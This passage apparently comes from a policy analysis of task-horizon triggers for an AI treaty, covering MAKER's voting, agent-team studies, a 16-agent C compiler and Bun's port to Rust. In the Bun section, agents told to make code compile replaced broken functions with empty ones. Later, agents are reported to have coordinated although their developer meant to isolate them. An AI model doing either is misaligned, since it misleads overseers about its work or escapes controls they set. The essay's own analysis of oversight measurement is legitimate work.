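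In MAKER, several agents attempt each step independently. The system collects answers until one leads every other by k votes, then adopts it. It also discards any answer that is unusually long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues treat a badly formatted answer as a sign that the agent's reasoning has gone wrong, so MAKER doesn't try to repair it as most software would.

Let p be the chance that one agent gets a step right. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, so the vote is a race between two candidates. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins by k, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence that the wrong answer wins by k. All the votes cancel except for the lead, so the swapped sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1−p)/p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

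1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

and a task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every time:

P(success) = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.99, each extra vote of required lead makes a wrong outcome about 99 times rarer. For a task of 1,048,575 steps, the formula gives:

| Lead needed to win (k) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong answer | Chance of completing every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
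| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each step needs about k / (2p − 1) answers on average, which is 3.1 at k = 3 and 4.1 at k = 4. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 therefore takes about a third more computing, and it raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%.

The required lead, k, also grows slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of success with p = 0.99, k has to be 4 for a million steps and 6 for a billion. Because k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, the total cost grows as s ln s, slightly faster than s. The agents voting on a step can work in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

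This depends on giving each agent only a few steps. If each agent took 1,000 steps, it would rarely get all of them right, and MAKER would have to collect a huge number of answers before enough of them matched. With p = 0.99 and the same k, the cost would be about 2.7 times higher at 100 steps per agent and about 23,000 times higher at 1,000.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Single models make a mistake within a few hundred moves.

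The researchers first estimated each candidate model's error rate on a sample of moves. Small models without a reasoning mode did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest proprietary option for a 95% chance of success. Its error rate was around one in a thousand when its answers were of normal length, so a lead of three votes was enough. Using agents without tools, MAKER made more than three million calls to the model and got every move right.

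Most moves needed only three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18 because several agents read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and discarding suspect answers removed many of these double errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

The run tests execution but not planning, because the researchers put the strategy into every agent's instructions: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. An agent following this rule only has to work out which disks are on top. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one.

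"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" presents splitting a long task among small models as a safer way to scale AI, since models that each see one narrow step are easier to contain and audit than one very capable model. But this approach creates a difficulty for a halt trigger, because an evaluator who tested gpt-4.1-mini on its own would learn little about what three million coordinated calls to it can achieve.

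### When the method works

Someone has to know how to split the task before the work starts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *InfiAgent* that MAKER suits logic problems with ready-made subtasks, but that nobody knows the intermediate goals of open-ended research in advance. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six systems that organize teams automatically almost always did worse than asking one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On a task with a lot of context, a split designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

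Agents can sometimes work out how to split a task themselves. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to break a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and vote on the proposals, then solve the pieces and vote on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Unlike multiplication, a research project usually has no textbook split.

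Each step must also depend on little information. A Hanoi agent needs only the last move and the positions of 20 disks, which fit on one line, so nothing has to be left out at a handoff. If handoffs lost something essential one time in a thousand, the run would fail after about a thousand moves, however many agents voted on each move. In a debugging job, by contrast, the next agent has to know what earlier agents tried and why it failed, which could fill many pages.

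Voting works only if the software can tell when two answers agree. MAKER counts exact matches, which is easy for a move in a puzzle. But there are many correct ways to write a program, so correct answers may not match and may split the vote. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports this effect. Sampling five programs and voting added only 2.0 points on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 0.5 points on a test of calls to software functions.

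In software, a team can test each attempt instead of voting, so it needs only one correct attempt rather than a majority. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, voting would lower that rate when the failed attempts give the same answer, but ten independent attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. The team still needs tests good enough to identify a correct attempt.

Voting requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, and this is the condition that fails most easily. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied MAKER's kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping. They gave the model the strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues had. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to win, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces per side, which take 143 moves. It solved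 16% with 12 pieces per side and none with 13, which take only 195 moves.

Most moves in these puzzles were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, often because it dropped a piece while copying a long row of identical ones. On those moves, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Length alone did not explain the failures, since in the same experiment GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle with 14 pieces per side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

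Pushkin and Abbé's remedy has agents predict eight moves ahead whenever they disagree, and combines predictions from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate at 13 pieces from zero to 76%, using nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. It isolates each step less than MAKER does, since an agent that looks ahead can sometimes see that a move leads to trouble.

When errors are related but not identical, extra votes are worth less than they appear. If N answers have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

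N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of ρ = 0.3, at which eight attempts count as 2.6. By the same formula, no number of attempts could ever count as more than 3.3. The correlations can be much higher than that. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured values between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from the same model, which often settles on a single wrong answer. Hanoi was unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and there was no move that it got wrong both times.

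It is unclear how far a team can reduce these correlations by making its members different. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each attempt its own reasoning strategy did not help, whereas *DIANOIA* reports that the successes of agents with contrasting roles, such as a sceptic and an explorer, were slightly negatively correlated. Using several models might help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models make errors on largely different moves. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on its multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

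### Broad tasks and dependent tasks

Some tasks, such as checking a thousand invoices, are long because they are broad, meaning they have many pieces that don't need one another's results. Others are long because they are dependent, with each step building on the last. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks in both ways. They made some more dependent by inserting steps that an agent couldn't skip, such as extra permission checks in an operating system. They made others broader by joining independent tasks, though an agent still had to keep work on one from disturbing another.

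On a broad task, a team's agents can all work at once, each piece stays short, and a mistake spoils only the piece it occurs in. On a dependent task, they have to wait for one another, and an error carries into every later step. A team can still do better than a single agent by starting each step with a fresh context and having agents vote on the result, but only if the conditions above hold at every step.

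Yu and colleagues gave AI systems the broad task of reading 80 academic papers, summarizing each one and rating its relevance. They counted the papers that received a summary with real content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 29 papers on average in Claude Code, and as few as 11 in one run. The same model covered all 80 every time in InfiAgent, a hierarchy of agents that records its progress in files and reads each paper in a separate call. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, which covered 67 papers with the file system and 3 when it relied on a compressed history of its own work instead. These counts don't measure the quality of the summaries.

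This gain would not lengthen a task horizon, because under METR's rule on splittable tasks, the review counts as one short task done 80 times.

### Did MAKER raise a task horizon?

Whether a million Hanoi moves count as a long task depends on the tools allowed. METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the AI. MAKER's agents had no tools, and a person writing out the moves by hand at five seconds each would need about 1,456 hours, or nearly nine working months. But METR's tasks mostly involve work on a computer, and a programmer could take just minutes to write a program that prints the solution. Models that fail to write out long solutions can also write a program that produces them, according to a report cited by Pushkin and Abbé. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps.

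The puzzle can also be split into independent parts. To move 20 disks, a player moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the 19 back on top. The starting position for each 19-disk stage is known in advance, so two people could work on the two stages separately. Repeating the split ten times gives 1,024 ten-disk puzzles and 1,023 single moves. METR's rule would probably exclude the whole task as trivially splittable, even though MAKER worked through it in order.

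MAKER therefore did not raise a horizon in METR's sense, and its method would probably do little for METR's typical long task. In a long debugging job, nobody knows the steps beforehand, each step depends on a long history, and two correct repairs rarely look alike. METR's results also suggest that the systems it tested fail for reasons other than accumulated slips. If a constant error rate per step were the only cause, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured 80% horizons are a quarter of the 50% horizons or less. A likely reason is that some tasks contain a step the system can't do at all, which voting doesn't fix. GPT-5's consistent failures on some tasks near its horizon fit this explanation.

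But this also means that METR's task collection leaves out the work at which teams have the greatest advantage. It excludes tasks that split easily and, as METR acknowledges, has none that require collaboration. An evaluator could test a large team on it, find little improvement over a single agent, and miss how much more the team can do on broad work. A trigger based on METR's tasks may therefore underestimate what agent teams can do, and testing teams instead of single systems would not correct this unless the tasks changed too.

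The undercount could be large. Suppose the two-month trigger means 334 working hours and a system has a 12-hour horizon with a slope of 1. That system would complete a one-hour task 92% of the time. If a two-month project split into 334 one-hour pieces that met all of MAKER's conditions, a team of these agents that tried each piece once would almost never complete them all. With voting at k = 3, the team would complete the project 82% of the time, using about three and a half attempts per piece. Its members' measured horizon would still be 12 hours, about a twenty-eighth of the trigger.

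However, if one piece in a hundred were a task that the system always fails, the team's chance of finishing would fall below 4%. The team would then need a different model for those pieces, or an organizer able to notice the failures and divide the work another way.

METR's rule also has a reasonable defence, since a system that does a lot of one-hour work in parallel may still be unable to solve a harder problem. Whether the rule suits a treaty on AI development depends on what limits the pace of research. If the main limit is a few long chains of reasoning, a horizon on dependent tasks measures the right thing. If the pace depends more on the number of experiments researchers can run and check, a large team of agents with short horizons could speed up research well before any of them reached the trigger.

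## What have agent teams achieved, and where do they fail?

Teams of AI agents have written a working C compiler in two weeks and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in 11 days. Both jobs had many separable parts and good tests. In controlled experiments, teams have performed anywhere from much better to much worse than a single agent. Few of these results show a team completing work that one agent could not have finished with more time or tokens.

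### Six kinds of work, five ways to organize it

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree. A hybrid team is a centralized team whose members also send each other some direct messages. The 2026 version covers 260 combinations of architecture, benchmark and model, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

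Every system had the same tools and instructions and the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team had fewer steps than a single agent. The results depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Change from the single agent's score, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% to +9.2% |
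| Workbench | Common office tasks | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. On financial analysis, the single agents averaged 34.9% and the centralized teams 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points. On planning, the single agents averaged 56.8% and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%.

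The logs contain a possible explanation. A question about a merger calls for news reports and regulatory filings, which a team can research at the same time. A single agent went through its sources one after another and covered too few. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the job.

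Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, which Yang and Shi (2026) explain in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. In that regression, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × b, where b is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at b = 0.17, or a score of about 45%.

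This threshold is uncertain. Yang and Shi note that the 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer the threshold only as a practical rule. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 further cases, but each case had only 20 tasks. The threshold is also hard to separate from the effect of task structure, because the planning tasks were both more sequential than the financial ones and easier for a single agent. A low single-agent score leaves room for a team to help but doesn't ensure that it will help much. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents averaged only 31.8%, well below the threshold, yet the best kind of team improved on them by just 9.2%.

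Even if the rule holds, teams might still help on tasks well beyond a system's horizon, so it offers little reassurance to someone drafting a horizon trigger. A system's success rate falls below the rule's 45% threshold on tasks only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as its horizon, depending on the slope of the curve.

The architectures also differed in how much they amplified errors. Kim and colleagues estimate a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, since a coordinator that checks its members' work can stop an error before it reaches the final answer. They derived these factors from the logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, but teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

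### What a fixed budget hides

Without equal budgets, researchers can't tell whether a team did better because of its organization or because it used more computing. Even Kim and colleagues matched budgets only loosely. According to Yang and Shi, the systems used similar numbers of reasoning tokens on average, but centralized teams took 27.7 turns per task and single agents took 7.2.

A treaty has to consider what a developer could achieve at any price, because a state or a laboratory could spend more. A team that does worse than a single agent on the same budget might outperform it with ten times as much, especially if the single agent has stopped gaining from extra tokens.

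*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when a team should outperform a single agent on the same fixed budget. In the main version of its model, every agent answers the same yes-or-no question. An agent's signal measures how much better it does than guessing, and is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.2 at 60% and 1 at 100%. A single agent with a budget of x has a signal of about k × x^β, where β measures how much it gains from more computing.

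Now divide a total budget B equally among N agents. The agents vote in groups of b, the groups' answers go into further votes, and so on up to a single answer. Each level of voting multiplies a weak signal by some gain α. There are ln N / ln b levels, so together they multiply it by N^s, where s = ln α / ln b. The team's signal is

k × (B/N)^β × N^s = k × B^β × N^(s−β)

A single agent with the whole budget has a signal of k × B^β, so the team outperforms it exactly when s is greater than β.

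Suppose β is 0.3 and agents vote in threes. If their errors are independent, each vote multiplies a weak signal by 1.5, which makes s 0.37. A team of 27 agents then has a signal 26% stronger than that of one agent with the same total budget. But if the three agents in a group share one answer half the time, each vote multiplies the signal by only 1.25, s falls to 0.20, and the team's signal is 27% weaker than the single agent's. Poor communication can do more damage. If one message in five conveys the wrong vote, each vote multiplies the signal by at most 0.9, so every extra level of voting brings the result closer to chance.

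Teams need several levels of voting only because a model can read a limited amount of text at once. If one agent could read every message, it would do at least as well as any hierarchy.

For a developer with plenty of computing, the relevant case is a single agent that has stopped improving. Then β is close to zero, and the team outperforms the single agent whenever the gain at each level is above 1, which is a much easier condition to meet. However, Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations, and their agents all work on the same question. The theory covers voting, as in MAKER's million-step puzzle run, but not a team that divides a project into different jobs.

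### Teams that serve a customer

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A language model played the customer, and a system passed if the conversation left the company's records or the customer's device in the right state. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the team's tokens at four times what a single agent needed in a fairly demanding conversation.

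The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic validity checks, and about the same in the other. The average loss was 28 points. In two of the combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better, but it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

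In this setting, the team completed no more tasks than one agent and saved no tokens, but it had a serious flaw, which Yang and Shi disclose. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders exactly as written. A fix raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not rerun the experiment with it. Using a different simulated customer also turned the tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The study is therefore good evidence that dividing a single conversation among agents can go badly, but weaker evidence that a better-connected team would also lose.

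### Teams on long tasks

Another October 2026 study, *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* by Shen, Wu and colleagues, is closer to what a horizon trigger would measure. It tested three single-agent scaffolds and nine existing team designs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 51 hard software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus as the models.

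An existing team design beat the best single-agent scaffold in only 3 of 34 comparisons. Picking the best of three single-agent scaffolds after seeing the results favors the single agent, but many of the gaps were large. On the hard software tasks with Sonnet 4.6, the best single agent solved 64.7% and the best existing team solved 43.1%.

The researchers had another model review the logs of six team designs on a subset of the command-line tasks. Agents in teams went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something the system had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. Newly started agents also made more errors in their first two steps, in some designs more than twice as many, apparently because they lacked background.

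Shen and colleagues then built a design meant to avoid these problems. It starts as a single agent and splits the task only when the work so far gives a reason to. Each new agent receives the original instruction, its own goal, the conditions for meeting that goal, and the checked results of any subtasks it depends on. A separate reviewer with a fresh context must approve each result before other agents can rely on it. With Sonnet 4.6, the system solved 64 of the 89 command-line tasks, compared with 51 for the best single agent. On the hard software tasks, it solved 34, compared with 33 for the best single agent.

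With Sonnet 4.6, the system still solved 60 command-line tasks when the researchers turned off splitting and the other ways agents could call on one another. Most of its 13-task lead must therefore have come from something else, possibly the independent reviews.

The researchers also reran the tasks the system had chosen to split, this time forbidding splitting. The system solved 3 of 15 command-line tasks instead of 7, and 10 of 24 software tasks instead of 15. Of the team experiments on open-ended work, this comes closest to showing that dividing a task lets a system finish something it otherwise could not. But the samples are small, and variation between runs could explain some of the difference. There was also no overall token limit, so a single agent that kept trying for longer might have solved some of the same tasks.

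### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's account of a much larger project. In it, 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and about $20,000 of computing. The compiler is 100,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. It can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

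No agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a job by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and started again in a fresh session. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment. He found high-quality test suites, wrote programs to check the results, and added stricter checks when new features kept breaking old ones.

The agents divided the work easily while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each could pick a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was one big task, and on it 16 agents were no more useful than one. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, a long-established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler did the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to lie in the files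 the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. A person came up with this split, and it depended on having a finished compiler to compare against, for which original research usually has no equivalent.

The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, its assembler and linker were still buggy, and some projects didn't compile. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked.

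He had set the same project for earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The improvement came from a stronger model, so organizing agents well doesn't fully make up for weak ones.

Carlini reports no attempt by a single instance of Opus 4.6, so his project can't show that the team did something one agent could not. The agents worked in short sessions and left notes for their successors, so one instance might have produced a similar compiler by running the same sessions in sequence, which would have taken about 32 weeks. The project does show a large gain in speed, though the model's ability still limited what the team could build.

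### Bun's move to Rust

Anthropic bought Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July by Bun's creator, describes moving Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust. It reports that the work took 11 days in May and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Instances of a pre-release Claude Fable 5, about 64 at once at the peak, translated 535,496 lines of code.

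Each loop had one instance that wrote code, two that looked for faults and one that applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. Much of the remaining checking relied on the shared tests. Bun already had about 60,000 of them, and they did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Once the agents had written the Rust code, the 64 instances divided about 16,000 compiler errors among themselves to fix.

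Sumner planned the conversion, tried it on three files first, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. He had to step in several times. Minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a folder began to undo one another's work. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced the broken functions with empty ones. Sumner changed their instructions rather than repairing the code by hand. The finished version passed all the existing tests on six platforms, but it introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed.

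Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port. At METR's 167 working hours a month, that is about 6,000 hours of labour, 18 times the proposed two-month trigger. But the agents converted 1,448 files largely file by file, so most of that labour did not have to be done in sequence. Under METR's rule on splittable tasks, the port therefore does not imply a horizon of thousands of hours.

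Sumner made the estimate himself, and he works for the company that sells the model. Some outside evidence indicates that the result is usable. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic ships the new Bun to its customers.

As with the compiler, nobody tried the job with a single agent. Running 64 instances for 11 days amounts to nearly two years of work for one instance, so the team made the project practical. Sumner says the realistic alternative was not doing it at all. For a treaty concerned with how fast AI research moves, a speed-up of that size may matter as much as a new ability.

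### Subagents in a commercial model

OpenAI sells a ready-made agent team as the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that ultra raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% with one agent to 91.9%. Ultra also raised its score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp (a test of web research) and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro (a test of finding security flaws in complex software).

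The Terminal-Bench gain is fewer than three of the 89 tasks, and repeated runs of a single system can differ by more than that. Still, all three scores rose. If Terminal-Bench behaved like METR's tasks, a rise from 88.8% to 91.9% would lengthen a horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, which is two to three months of progress at the pace the two-month proposal assumes.

OpenAI says that ultra uses more tokens and finishes sooner, although it estimated the times from simulations. It doesn't report how a single agent would score with as many tokens as the four agents use together. The figures suggest greater speed and a small gain in score, but they don't show whether the gain came from teamwork or from the extra tokens.

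### No team on METR's chart

METR has not published a task horizon for a team that divides up its tasks. The nearest result is its February 2026 test of Claude Code, which can start subagents but gave no significant gain over a plain loop.

To measure what teamwork adds, evaluators could run one model on the same long tasks in three ways: as a single agent with an ordinary token budget, as a single agent with the team's whole token budget, and as a team. If the team beat only the agent with the ordinary budget, the extra tokens would explain its success. If it also beat the agent with the larger budget, organizing the agents as a team would have helped. Evaluators would also need to record how long each system took, because a team that only matched the score of the agent with the larger budget might still finish weeks earlier.

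They would also need to confirm that the single agents worked alone, because agents can act as a team without being designed to. METR reported in August 2026 that agents had coordinated even though their developer had meant to isolate them.

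## What would each choice of unit catch, and what would it miss?

The parties could apply a horizon trigger to any of four units: a model in a reference scaffold, fixed in advance so that every model faces the same conditions; a model in the best scaffold anyone knows; a named product as customers use it; or an agent team with a stated budget.

A bare model is not a serious candidate, because without tools it can only answer in text. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a 50% horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra when it answers without first writing out its reasoning. On METR's chart, an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a horizon of at least 16 hours when run in a scaffold. The two figures come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable, but a halt triggered by the bare model's horizon would probably come long after scaffolded systems had passed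 the same threshold.

The two-month proposal is meant to stop development before AI can take over the research that improves AI. The unit must therefore capture that ability whether it comes from the model, the software or the organization of a team. Two laboratories that measure the same system should get the same number, and that number should still be valid years after signing. The unit should also be hard to game, affordable to measure, and unlikely to force a halt when nobody has built a dangerous system.

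### Errors that affect every unit

METR wrote in its January note that the uncertainty in its horizon estimates has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and is higher for recent models. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* gives a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

Suppose a system's true horizon is 234 hours, which is 70% of a 334-hour trigger, and the 95% range for measurements is a factor of two either way. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, an evaluator would measure the system above the trigger about one time in six. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection, so rerunning the same tasks would do little to reduce it.

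A treaty can't keep the same tasks indefinitely either, because they would become too easy to measure newer models. But replacing them would change the measured horizon of every system, including those that inspectors had already passed. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

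METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. On its results page, METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the whole result than when a program scored it. A trigger could therefore fire for a system that can't yet do two months of real research. This doesn't favor one unit over another, so drafters would have to allow for it in the task length they set for the trigger.

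### One scaffold for every model

A reference scaffold gives the most repeatable number. Two inspectors who run the same model in the same software, with the same tasks and token budget, should get results that differ only by chance. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, recommends the scaffold mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, according to Zhang and colleagues. Better software written elsewhere can't change an existing model's number, which stays the same as long as the tasks do. A party would therefore know when it signed which of its models were below the trigger.

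METR picks a scaffold to suit each new model, so its chart reflects something between a reference scaffold and the best scaffold known.

A reference scaffold can understate what a model can do, and by different amounts for different models. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same puzzles are the extreme case. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with three models of similar ability, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on 100 software tasks. Their minimal scaffold did not compress long histories or retry failed commands. An improved version did both, and a full version also checked each step and could return to an earlier state after an error.

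Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. On the logistic curve, gains of that size lengthen a horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. If all three were close to a trigger, the choice of reference scaffold could decide which developer had to halt. But the leads were only 0.5 to 2.5 points, which chance alone could produce with 100 tasks run twice.

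A fixed scaffold also becomes outdated. Zhang and colleagues, citing an Anthropic engineering post, write that the assumptions built into a scaffold go out of date faster than models improve. They also cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. A scaffold built to help the models of 2026 could hold back those of 2029.

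Developers could exploit this without obvious cheating, because a model trained heavily in its developer's own scaffold can score many points lower in another. A laboratory that trained its models this way for ordinary commercial reasons would also lower their official horizons.

Drafters can answer much of this objection with a margin. If the reference scaffold understated every model's horizon by half, they could set the trigger at 167 hours instead of 334. METR's tests suggest that the margin needn't be enormous. In reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which complains that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, METR staff said they had. Besides comparing scaffolds on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, none of which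 showed a major improvement.

Those trials used tasks far shorter than two months, though, and nobody knows how large the understatement would be for two-month tasks. A treaty based on a reference scaffold would still need someone to look for better scaffolds, so that inspectors could keep measuring the understatement.

### The best scaffold anyone knows

A developer whose model is close to the trigger is unlikely to be running it in a light scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent. Some programmers who use agents daily complain that METR measures horizons with one model working alone in a light scaffold. They use several models for their different strengths, organize their code so that agents can navigate it, and give agents the reference material they need. Others reply that METR tuned its scaffolds extensively, and that these outperformed many commercial ones of the time but still improved results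 less than waiting six months for a better model would have. If the programmers who complain are right, a trigger based on a light scaffold would fire too late.

A model's best-scaffold horizon can rise without any further training. Suppose inspectors measure a model's 50% horizon at 200 hours when the treaty takes effect. A year later, an unconnected programmer publishes a scaffold that raises the model's success on 200-hour tasks from 50% to 60%. If the model's success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its horizon doubles to 400 hours, past the trigger. The developer has not changed the model, and may by then have given it to thousands of customers.

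Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, described this problem before METR introduced its horizons. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and small amounts of extra training on better data. To compare them, they asked how much more computing the original training would have needed to give the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, then

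compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and time. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on short programming exercises, though it took about 80 times as much computing to run.

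Most of the techniques had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues did not run experiments, had little confidence in any single estimate, and noted that many techniques helped with only one kind of task. But they expected that many people could extend a leading model's abilities, possibly in ways nobody had anticipated, because the techniques cost so little. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

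Competent scaffolds usually perform similarly on coding tasks of a few hours, as the 2026 comparisons found, so the large gains of 2023 are a poor guide to what the next scaffold will add to a leading model. Developers have also moved some of the old gains into training. For example, asking a model to reason step by step was one of the add-ons in the 2023 review, but today's reasoning models learn to do it during training.

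But software can now search for better scaffolds on its own. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that automatically revised GPT-5.4's scaffold and raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. If those tasks behaved like METR's, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.45 to 1.9 without any training. These searches should take fewer resources as models get better at programming.

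A rise of this kind is a real warning. If a model plus some new software can do two months of research, the dangerous capability exists, no matter who wrote the software. But the trigger would penalize a party for someone else's work, and states may be reluctant to sign a treaty on those terms.

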